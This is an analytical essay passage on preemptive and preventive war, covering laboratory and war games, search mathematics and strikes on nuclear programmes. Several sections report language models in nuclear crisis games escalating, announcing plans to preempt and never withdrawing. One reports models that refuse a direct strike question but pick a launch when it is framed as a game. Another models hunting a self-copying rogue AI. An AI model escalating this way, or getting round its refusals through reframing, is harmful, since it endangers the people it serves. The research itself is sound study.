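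The main reply to Reiter is that deterrence keeps preemptive wars rare. Governments can see which confrontations might tempt both sides to strike first, and they avoid them. Schelling's account of nuclear crises supports this. He argued that the risk of accidental war rises with tension, and that this risk discourages a government from starting a crisis even if it does not expect a deliberate attack. He also warned that surviving a crisis does not show it was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If each of twenty crises carried a 2 percent chance of a preemptive war, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of them led to one.

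This reply is good for nuclear powers but weaker for other states. Deterrence can explain why a dangerous crisis never happened, but not why governments that did go to war, dozens of times since 1815, nearly always did so for reasons other than fear of being struck first. Reiter's count is therefore decent evidence that this fear rarely starts a war by itself. It is much weaker evidence about how likely the fear is to start a war in a severe nuclear crisis, because there have been so few such crises.

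### Laboratory games

Experiments can isolate fear in a way that history can't. For *Preemptive strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi designed a game in which two players each have a red button. According to *What Lies Beneath*, an article on the popular psychology site Hey Sigmund, a player who presses the button loses 100 points, takes 1,000 from the other player and disables the other's button. If neither presses, both finish with 1,500, the highest possible payoff. A player can therefore gain by attacking only if doing so prevents an attack.

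In an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, a "significant proportion" of players struck when they thought the opponent could attack. Hey Sigmund reports that most did. Whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group made no difference. These were what psychologists call minimal groups, which sort people by something trivial.

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on how the game came about, Simunovic calls staying passive clearly the better choice because it yields the most money. This seems wrong if many other players will press the button. The quicker player disables the slower one, so if both reach for the button, each has perhaps an even chance of being first, and the average loss, m, is about 550. Striking is then the better choice if the share of other players who strike is above 100/(100 + 1,000 − 550), or about 18 percent. If more than half of them strike, a person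 who strikes has judged them correctly. The game may show how fear becomes accurate once enough people share it, rather than how people give in to unreasonable fear.

When a player simply attacks, it is hard to tell whether the motive was fear or spite. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), therefore tested the two separately. Fear led people to pay a small cost to inflict a larger one on someone else, but spite did not.

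Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, reached a similar conclusion with a longer game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all earnings, can earn far less from then on and cannot retaliate. They ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

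The feedback model starts with 5 percent who would strike even without fear of being attacked, and fear then increases the number who strike. In Abbink and de Haan's laboratory, almost no one would have struck without that fear, but players behaved as if some would. If the same is true elsewhere, information about what the other side actually wants could remove much of the danger, though it would be little use against an adversary who really is aggressive.

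Most participants in these experiments are students playing for modest sums. The small sums matter less than they seem to, because multiplying a, b and m by a million leaves the threshold unchanged. A bigger problem is that, in the laboratory, a is very small compared with b. A player who strikes loses 100 points, while a government that strikes first kills people and may lose its allies. Israel accepted the first blow in October 1973 for that kind of reason. Students also decide alone within minutes and usually know nothing about their opponent. The games are good evidence that fear can cause an attack without greed or hatred, because the experimenter controls who faces a threat. Their strike rates are not a sound basis for estimating how often governments would attack.

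### War games with human players

War games give players a role and a fuller story than laboratory games do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players. The game tested whether uncertainty about technology leads to preemption or to restraint. It also tested whether certainty might be the danger, because a side that trusts its own technology could attack the enemy's weapons more aggressively.

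A government that suspects hackers have disabled its missiles has a plausible reason to launch while it still can. The suspicion raises b, the loss from waiting to be attacked, and so lowers the threshold. Yet Schneider and colleagues report that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities did not seem to create an immediate incentive for preemption in the games. The model's logic could still hold, because a hacked missile force may also be less useful for striking first, which raises a, and the players may have judged that a nuclear war would be terrible whoever started it.

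Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that she generally divides players into groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. The game resembles a national security council meeting. Each group makes one decision, so 580 players in groups of that size yield only about 100 to 145 observations. That is still a large sample for war games, where researchers have often drawn conclusions from a handful of sessions.

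In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that randomly varying what players knew about the rival's use of AI had no observable effect on strategy. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, since a small set of games can easily miss a moderate effect, and the players had to imagine capabilities that nobody had yet used in a nuclear crisis. But using experienced players does address the objection to laboratory games that students don't think like officials.

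Even an experienced player who orders a nuclear attack in a war game doesn't suffer the consequences, which might make people reckless. Players who know that colleagues are watching might instead be unusually responsible. War games can show which arguments people raise, which options they overlook and whether changing one fact in the scenario changes their choices, but researchers can't use them to estimate how likely war is.

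### War games played by language models

Researchers have recently given the same roles to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models are cheap to run many times, and researchers can change one line of the scenario while keeping the rest the same. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended as soon as one attacked. This setup closely resembles Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game.

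Adding a third player, or a known final round, shifted conflict towards simultaneous attacks. The formula may explain the effect of a third player. Suppose a side will attack if it thinks the chance of being struck is above one third, and it thinks each rival has a 20 percent chance of striking. It will wait if it has one rival, but if it has two who decide independently, the chance that at least one strikes is 36 percent, so it will attack if the costs are the same. Schelling found that time has a similar effect, because a small chance of irrational attack on each turn adds up. At 5 percent a turn, the total chance passes one half after fourteen turns.

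In the basic game, the models' private written reasoning was divided between arguing for a precautionary first strike and trying to keep cooperation going. With three players, it focused more on preemption and vulnerability. Letting the models talk to each other reduced mutual first strikes. They proposed informal rules and appealed to their history of cooperation, although some openly announced that they meant to dominate or preempt. The remaining wars were more often one-sided attacks. Communication and trust also helped in the human experiments, but talking may make a player an easier target for a deceiver.

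In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, made GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. One scenario centered on the fear of a first strike. The AI models' apparent reluctance to use nuclear weapons did little to stop escalation, though full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides found each other's threats credible, conflict accelerated, which fits a theory of reciprocal fear but contradicts a simple theory of deterrence. No AI model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although some reduced the level of violence.

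Human leaders do sometimes withdraw, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne's models may therefore be poor substitutes for human leaders, whatever the games show about the models themselves. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks, praised the study's design, which made each model reflect and forecast before acting. It also criticised the sweeping conclusion that such games prove AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation if armed forces build it into their decision systems. That criticism is fair, because Payne's games test models that control a whole country, while an officer using a model as an adviser can ignore it and would have other advice.

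The wording of the task also affects what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two fictional countries over a resource. Nine models choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only one country has nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear first strike can't be its motive for launching. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. So a model that refuses the direct question may still choose a launch in planning software that presents it as a number on a scale.

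## How many hunters it takes to find a hidden attacker

The models of surprise attack assume that each side knows where the other is. But hunters must first find a submarine, a missile launcher on a truck or a fugitive with a bomb, and the attacker may strike while they are still looking. The mathematics of search dates largely from the Second World War, when scientists advised the Allies on hunting German submarines. The American mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out much of it.

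### Searching at random

Suppose a target is hiding in one of A equally likely places, and each of N hunters effectively covers k places a day. The sweep rate, k, accounts for missed targets. A hunter who searches 20 places a day but would overlook the target half the time has a sweep rate of 10. The hunters keep no shared record, so they are as likely to search a place that has been searched before as any other.

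In a short time dt they cover N·k·dt places, and the chance that the target is in one of them is N·k·dt/A. If P is the probability that the target is still hidden, P shrinks by a fraction N·k/A each day. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so after t days

chance of finding the target = 1 − e^(−N·k·t/A).

McCue (1990) derives the same formula differently in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, a study for the US National Defense University. If all the area the hunters sweep were cut into confetti and scattered over the region, the formula would give the share of the region covered by at least one piece. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), a paper on underwater robots, follows Koopman in letting the detection rate vary with the positions of searcher and target.

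If an attacker is hidden in one of 10,000 places and each hunter checks 10 places a day for 30 days, ten hunters make 3,000 checks, including repeats, and have a probability of 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, of finding the attacker. With a hundred hunters, the probability rises to 95 percent.

Hunters who divide the region without overlap do better than hunters who search at random. Ten coordinated hunters would cover 30 percent of the places in 30 days, and a hundred would cover the whole region in ten days. Coordination makes little difference to a small force, whose members seldom search the same places. It matters more when the search must be nearly complete, because a random search takes three times the effort of one full sweep to cover 95 percent of the places, and 4.6 times to cover 99 percent.

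The same waste appears if N hunters each pick one of N places at random. A given hunter misses the target with probability 1 − 1/N, and they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 37 percent as N grows. The hunters therefore cover only about 63 percent of the places, although there are enough hunters to cover them all. They can do even worse if they all have the same information and each starts with the most likely place, because they will all start in the same one.

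### Finding the target before it strikes

An attacker seldom announces a date. Suppose that the target is equally likely to strike on any day, at an average rate μ, while the hunters find it at rate λ = N·k/A. Finds and strikes then compete in the ratio λ to μ, and the hunters win the race with probability

λ / (λ + μ).

If the attacker takes 100 days to strike on average, μ is 0.01 a day. Ten hunters also have a λ of 0.01, so they have an even chance of finding the attacker before it strikes. A hundred hunters succeed 91 percent of the time.

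A coordinated sweep for a target that stays put takes T = A/(N·k) days, and the hunters are equally likely to reach the target at any point in that time. Their chance of winning is (1 − e^(−μT))/(μT).

| Hunters | Found in 30 days, random search | Found in 30 days, coordinated | Found before it strikes, random search | Found before it strikes, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 50% | 63% |
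| 30 | 59% | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 91% | 95% |

With a fixed deadline, adding hunters quickly makes failure very unlikely. In a race against the attacker, adding hunters helps much more slowly, because the attacker may strike in the first few days. Raising random searchers' chance of winning that race from 91 to 99 percent takes a thousand hunters.

### Targets that copy themselves

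A computer worm copies itself, and a rogue AI might do so too. If each copy produces another at rate r and hunters find and remove each copy at rate λ, the expected number of copies falls at rate λ − r, or grows if r is larger. The hunters can be confident of eliminating every copy only if λ exceeds r. Otherwise they need luck, and their chances are best while there are few copies. If copies appear twice as fast as hunters find them, the hunters have a 50 percent chance of eliminating a single copy and all its descendants, but only about one chance in a thousand of eliminating them all once there are ten copies.

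Even a λ larger than r doesn't guarantee safety, because any copy might strike in the meantime. Let x be the chance that hunters find one copy and all its descendants before any of them strikes. The first thing to happen to the copy is a find, a strike or a duplication. After a duplication, the hunters have to eliminate two independent lines, which they do with probability x². So

x = (λ + r·x²) / (λ + μ + r).

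Keeping the average of 100 days to a strike, now for each copy separately, gives these results:

| Each copy duplicates, on average | 10 hunters win | 100 hunters win |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 91% |
| Every 20 days | 16% | 85% |
| Every 10 days | 9% | 73% |
| Every 5 days | 5% | 46% |

In the last row, a thousand hunters would still win about 99 percent of the time. The table assumes that finding one copy gives the hunters no clues to the others and that handling each find takes no time. Their odds would be better with such clues and worse if handling were slow.

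### Where to look, and what wastes the search

Hunters usually have some idea where the target is. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) recounts how Koopman worked out the way to divide a fixed amount of effort when the target is stationary. The rule is to spend each hour where it has the best chance of success at that moment. If the target has an 80 percent chance of being in the northern half of the region and a 20 percent chance of being in the southern half, hunters should search only the north until their failure to find it there makes the two halves equally likely.

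Ten hunters never reach that point in 30 days, so they should spend all their time in the north, which raises their chance of success from 26 to 36 percent. The best use of the same information raises a hundred hunters' chance only from 95 to 96 percent. If the hundred split their time 80–20 to match the probabilities, they spend too much of it searching the north again, and their chance falls to 93 percent, which is worse than if they ignored the information and searched both halves equally.

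A moving target weakens a coordinated sweep because it may slip into an area that hunters have already cleared. If a launcher reveals its position by firing and then drives off at speed v, the circle in which it could be keeps widening. When N searchers arrive after a delay τ and each sweeps an area k per hour, their coverage of that circle, added up over all later times, is N·k/(π·v²·τ). This total is finite, so even an endless random search may fail. If the launcher keeps moving at 30 km/h and four aircraft each sweep 500 square kilometres an hour, they find it 94 percent of the time when they arrive after 15 minutes, but only 51 percent of the time when they arrive after an hour. *Search for Smart Evaders With Swarms of Sweeping Agents* (2021) plans sweeps that keep the team's sensors over as much as possible of the area where the evaders might be.

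The target can also choose a hiding place that makes it harder to find. In a game that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs posed in 1965, a monster hunts a princess in a dark room. In Shmuel Gal's solution, she runs to a random spot, waits there for a while and then moves to another. Waiting too long lets a systematic search reach her, while constant running makes her more likely to bump into the monster.

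False contacts waste time even if the target does nothing clever. If a hunter meets f false contacts per day of searching and spends h days on each, the sweep rate falls from k to k/(1 + f·h). Suppose 2 percent of harmless places look suspicious and each suspicious place takes five days to check. A hunter who searches ten places a day then loses a day to false contacts for every day of searching. A hundred hunters therefore do the work of fifty, and their chance of success in 30 days falls from 95 to 78 percent.

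### The search for U-boats in the Bay of Biscay

From 1941, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed between the Atlantic and ports in occupied France. U-boats had to surface to recharge the batteries that powered them underwater, and aircraft could find them while they were surfaced.

Wartime analysts measured the hunt by its operational sweep rate: the number of sightings divided by the flying hours and by the density of U-boats in the Bay. The result is in square miles per hour, as if the aircraft had searched that much sea perfectly. Dividing by hours and density matters because raw sightings also rise when more aircraft fly or more U-boats pass. McCue gives monthly figures based partly on the war diary of the German submarine commander, Karl Dönitz. Combining the months gives the following rates:

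| Period | What had changed | Flying hours | Sightings | Sweep rate (sq. miles/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun–Sep 1942 | British add radar and searchlights for night attacks | 13,650 | 122 | 228 |
| Oct 1942–Jan 1943 | Germans install Metox, a radar warning receiver | 15,230 | 61 | 60 |
| Feb–Mar 1943 | British begin fitting a radar that Metox can't detect | 9,000 | 74 | 99 |
| Apr–Jul 1943 | New radar in full use; U-boats surface by day and shoot at aircraft | 24,150 | 291 | 160 |
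| Aug 1943–Jan 1944 | U-boats stay submerged as long as possible and later get a better receiver | 39,000 | 84 | 32 |

The sweep rate varied sevenfold and was lowest when the British flew most. McCue found that daylight accounted for only 14 percent of the variation, and the swings remained after he removed the yearly cycle. The most effective German measure was the order to stay underwater, which needed no new equipment.

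McCue also estimated the sweep rate from the range of each side's equipment and the hours U-boats spent on the surface. For the winter of 1942–43, his random-search model gave 64 to 73 square miles an hour, close to the 60 calculated from sightings. It was less accurate for June and July 1943, giving 96 and 57 when the rates calculated from sightings were 181 and 118. With perfectly coordinated aircraft, the model gave 246 and 123 for those months, so the real patrols fell between random search and perfect coordination.

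The later German receiver, Naxos, allows a more specific test. Koopman had a theorem for searches in which the target may notice the searcher first and hide. McCue assumed that the radar swept a strip 10 miles wide and that the receiver detected aircraft across 30 miles. Under the theorem, the radar's effective width then falls to 3.2 miles, or 32 percent of its previous width. Based on past experience, wartime analysts had expected 149 sightings in this period, and the aircraft made 46, or 31 percent. McCue's widths were rough estimates, so the near-perfect match is partly luck, but the theory did predict the size of the effect.

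From January 1942 to January 1944, aircraft reported 670 sightings of U-boats and sank 44 U-boats, about one for every fifteen sightings. λ in the race formula has to be the rate at which hunters stop the target, which can be much lower than the rate at which they find it.

False alarms hurt U-boats more than the aircraft hunting them. An aircraft lost little by investigating a false contact, since it was going to fly all night anyway, and German radar decoys achieved little. A U-boat that dived because of a false alarm needed half an hour on the surface to replace the energy it had used. McCue calculated that a U-boat crew using the Naxos radar warning receiver would get about seven false alarms for each aircraft that had actually detected their boat.

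The patrols were nevertheless worthwhile. McCue estimated that they took about 78,000 hours of labour per submarine sunk, while building a submarine took at least 250,000. The patrols also slowed the U-boats that survived. A crossing took about 42 hours if the boat spent half that time on the surface, but 125 hours if it surfaced for only 13, which left less time to attack ships.

Aircraft still saved more ships by protecting threatened convoys than by hunting. Philip Morse and George Kimball, two of the wartime analysts, estimated that in late 1942 a hundred hunting flights in the Bay saved about five merchant ships, while a hundred flights protecting convoys known to be in danger saved about thirty. If nobody knew which convoys were in danger, the figure for protective flights fell to three. Guarding was therefore better when defenders had good intelligence about the attacker's targets,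 but without it, searching for the attacker was slightly better than guarding everything.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, which the US-led coalition tried to destroy from the air. Commanders first concentrated on Iraq's air defenses and turned to the mobile launchers four days into the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. The magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that the coalition flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, most of them in the first three weeks. Iraq fired 86 missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, so the coalition flew about 29 sorties per missile.

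The number of launchers these sorties destroyed is much less certain. Combat Aircraft's *facing missile threat*, a magazine column written 27 years later, calls the results inconclusive and still hotly debated. According to SOF News' *Desert Storm*, launcher crews camouflaged their vehicles, often moved at night and left quickly after firing, while decoys attracted aircraft and pilots' kills were hard to confirm. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the official study of the air campaign, had no access to Iraqi records and warned that even the number of tanks destroyed was open to dispute. Analysts therefore can't calculate a sweep rate for this hunt as they can for the Bay of Biscay. They knew how much the coalition flew, but they had no Iraqi equivalent of Dönitz's diary to show how many launchers there were and how many survived.

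The launch rate is better documented. GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive, records an average of five launches a day in the first ten days and one a day in the last 33, and it attributes the fall to the hunt. This is plausible, because a crew that expects aircraft overhead will spend more time hiding and less time preparing to fire. The hunters would then have lowered μ, the rate of attack, even if they seldom found anyone. But Iraq could also have been saving its missiles or running out of launchers for other reasons, and we can't observe what the launch rate would have been without the hunt. Even at the lower rate, one missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran on 25 February and killed 28 people.

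Some of the more convincing finds came from people on the ground. A retired American general reported that commandos found nine launchers under a bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An aircraft might fly over that bridge repeatedly without detecting them, and the random-search formula doesn't account for places where searching again doesn't help.

### What an intelligent opponent changes

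The formula assumes that each look is an independent chance. *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target* (2023) also assumes this, but it allows for periods when the target is camouflaged and a look can't succeed. If all the hunters use the same sensor or software, they may share a blind spot. Suppose the target has a 20 percent chance of having found a hiding method that defeats them all. A hundred hunters then succeed 76 percent of the time instead of 95, and adding more similar hunters can't raise the success rate above 80 percent. Adding ten hunters who use a different method may help more than adding a thousand similar ones.

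If hunters concentrate on the likeliest places, a clever opponent can move to the others. In the Bay of Biscay, the Allied answer was to make every choice equally dangerous. In December 1942, an aircraft could sweep a path nearly twice as wide by day as by night, yet McCue's version of the rule put only 21 percent of flying in daylight. Nights needed more flying because they were twice as long and each aircraft covered less area per hour. With this split, U-boats had nothing to gain by preferring day or night. The rule keeps hunters from being outguessed, but it gives up some efficiency against a careless target.

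The race assumes that μ, the rate at which the attacker strikes, stays the same however many hunters there are. Launcher crews who stay hidden may attack less often, but an attacker with a single weapon may use it early if it sees the hunters closing in, much as a side that fears a first strike may strike first itself. If having ten times as many hunters makes the attacker strike ten times as fast, the hunters are no more likely to find it first. Keeping the hunt secret can then help more than adding hunters, although a secret hunt can't make the attacker too cautious to act.

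Sweep rates also change, but an opponent needs time to change them. The Germans recovered one of the new British radars from a crashed bomber almost as soon as it entered service, but took about six months to connect it with their submarine losses. They first suspected infrared detectors, then their own receivers, partly because a British prisoner told them that aircraft were homing in on the receivers. In McCue's data, an advantage seemed to last roughly four or five months, though the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. An advantage that long can decide the race to find an attacker who needs a hundred days to strike.

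## Bombing and sabotaging weapons programmes before they finish

Hitting a half-built reactor is the easier part of a preventive strike because, unlike a missile launcher, it can't be moved and hidden. It is much harder to tell how much time the strike gains, because nobody can observe what the other country would have done if left alone. The longest argument about this concerns Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

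### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor. Iraq had asked for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, nevertheless called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running. Ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian died, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

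Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared days later that Israel would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. This became known as the Begin doctrine. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) traces the doctrine to the strikes on Iran. Many American officials came to believe that the raid had spared them from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

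Reiter (2005) disputed this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. He began with estimates of how fast the reactor could have made plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg, so dividing 5 kg by each estimated rate gives the shortest time in which Iraq could have collected enough for one bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Shortest time to one bomb's worth |
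|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid (2004) | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, estimating in 1981 that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

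Iraq would have found it difficult to evade inspection. French technicians worked at the reactor constantly and filed daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods, and the reactor would have used far more fuel than research required. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, argued that Iraq could have invented excuses to keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter answered that Iraq could not run the reactor without the foreign technicians and their fuel. That seems right for the 1980s, though France's agreement gave its technicians access only until 1989.

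Reiter also described how Iraq expanded and hid its nuclear weapons programme after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam freed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

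In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi sources that were unavailable to researchers before the 2003 invasion. She found that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. In a Belfer Center policy brief of the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how, which it could have used later in a better reactor free of inspectors.

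The two scholars disagree about the years before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, whereas Braut-Hegghammer found no real weapons programme then. Reiter's source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Several people who knew the programme accused Hamza of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account looks sounder here.

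Tamsett made the best case for the raid, arguing that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because losing the reactor had forced it to start again with uranium. Reiter replied that Iraq would not have had one by then anyway, since its scientists had not solved basic problems of bomb design. In August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Estimates of when they would have had enough enriched uranium for a first bomb or two ranged from 1993 to 1995.

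Barak's figure of 15 years is therefore very hard to defend. But the claim that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer is weaker than it sounds. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb, so he might have expanded the programme even without the Israeli attack. Whatever the raid's effect, the programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors.

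### Syria's reactor and Stuxnet

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had helped build and which was not yet running. Israel's prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission militarily simple but feared the reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning. After the strike, Syria bulldozed the site, and few leaders condemned the attack.

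The bombing of Syria's reactor is probably the clearest success on record, because no confirmed evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it. Syria depended on a foreign supplier and had put everything into one building. It also fell into civil war in 2011, which would have disrupted any new attempt.

The Stuxnet worm destroyed machines at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz without a bombing raid. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took roughly 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. Obama administration officials estimated that the sabotage delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, according to press reports in 2012.

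Sceptics pointed out that Natanz kept producing low-enriched uranium through 2010 at least as fast as before, because Iran had other machines to run. Iran might have expanded faster without the malware, but losing a ninth of its machines did not stop the programme, since it could make more.

### What sixteen attacks can show

The best-known comparison, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped because the United States did not know they existed.

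Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that worked came long before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when strikes are hardest to justify in law. The decision rule for striking first leads to a similar tradeoff. An early strike has a good chance of succeeding (a high s), but the attacker has little evidence that a weapon is coming (a low p). Later the evidence improves, but by then there are more sites to hit and more people who know how to rebuild them.

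In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer proposed a similar pattern. A country at the start of nuclear research may give up after an attack because rebuilding is too costly. A country close to making its own fuel could go either way. A country that already makes it might respond by rushing to build a bomb, and here she named Iran. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, since there was no such case to test it on.

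Sixteen is also a generous count, because the targets that Fuhrmann lists in countries without nuclear weapons belonged to only four programmes: Nazi Germany's, whose heavy water came from a plant in occupied Norway, and those of Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several of the attacks hit the same plant. None of the four had built a bomb by 2007, but Germany and Iraq had lost wars that would have stopped their programmes anyway. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to strike when they thought a country might use nuclear weapons. If those countries are also the most determined to build them, a simple comparison of programmes that were attacked with those that weren't would make strikes look less effective than they are.

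Countries that were nearly attacked offer a rough comparison. President Kennedy seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites, and China tested a weapon in 1964. Indira Gandhi approved an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Pakistan went on to build a bomb, but a strike might well have started a war. In 1994 the United States chose a deal with North Korea over bombing. North Korea froze its programme for several years but later tested a weapon.

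These cases show that a raid can destroy a reactor without ending the programme, as in Iraq, and that a programme can end for good after losing its only plant, as Syria's apparently did. They don't show how often either happens or give a reliable figure for the average delay.

### Iran, June 2025 to December 2026

Iran in 2025 was a much harder target than Iraq was in 1981. It had several enrichment plants, one of them deep inside a mountain at Fordow, beyond the reach of Israeli bombs. It also had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further to about 90 percent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

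Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, bombing its sites and killing many of its leading figures, according to PIR Center's *Strikes on Iran are not the victory many think* (2025). On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors.

Estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme diverged within days. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/26/25* (2025) covered an early US intelligence report that put the delay at only a few months. On 25 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. A few days later, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran could be enriching again within months. In early July, the Pentagon estimated a delay of about two years. CSIS's *Disruption or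 Dismantlement* ties the length of the delay to whether the strikes had destroyed the plants, cut off access to the uranium, or left underground sites intact.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding an industry and making one bomb are different tasks. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the enrichment work that weapons-grade material needs. Suppose a country's plants could turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in six months, and a strike destroys 95 percent of their capacity. Starting from natural uranium, the country would now need ten years. Starting from 60 percent, it would need about five weeks, up from less than two days before the strike. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device, so killing the people who know how may delay it more than destroying another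 hall of centrifuges. But the surviving scientists would keep their knowledge, as the Arms Control Association and other critics of the strikes argued at the time.

The most important question is where the uranium is, and the strikes made that much harder to answer. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The agency estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency said in its report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's present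 size, composition or location. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to a weapon, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran said talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. In early November the US military offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests its knowledge was incomplete too.

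Iraq worked in secret after 1981, and Iran has kept inspectors away since 2025. Historians can now read what Saddam decided, but there is no public evidence that Iran's leaders have ordered a bomb, and nobody outside Iran can confirm that they haven't. Braut-Hegghammer's warning about advanced programmes therefore remains untested.

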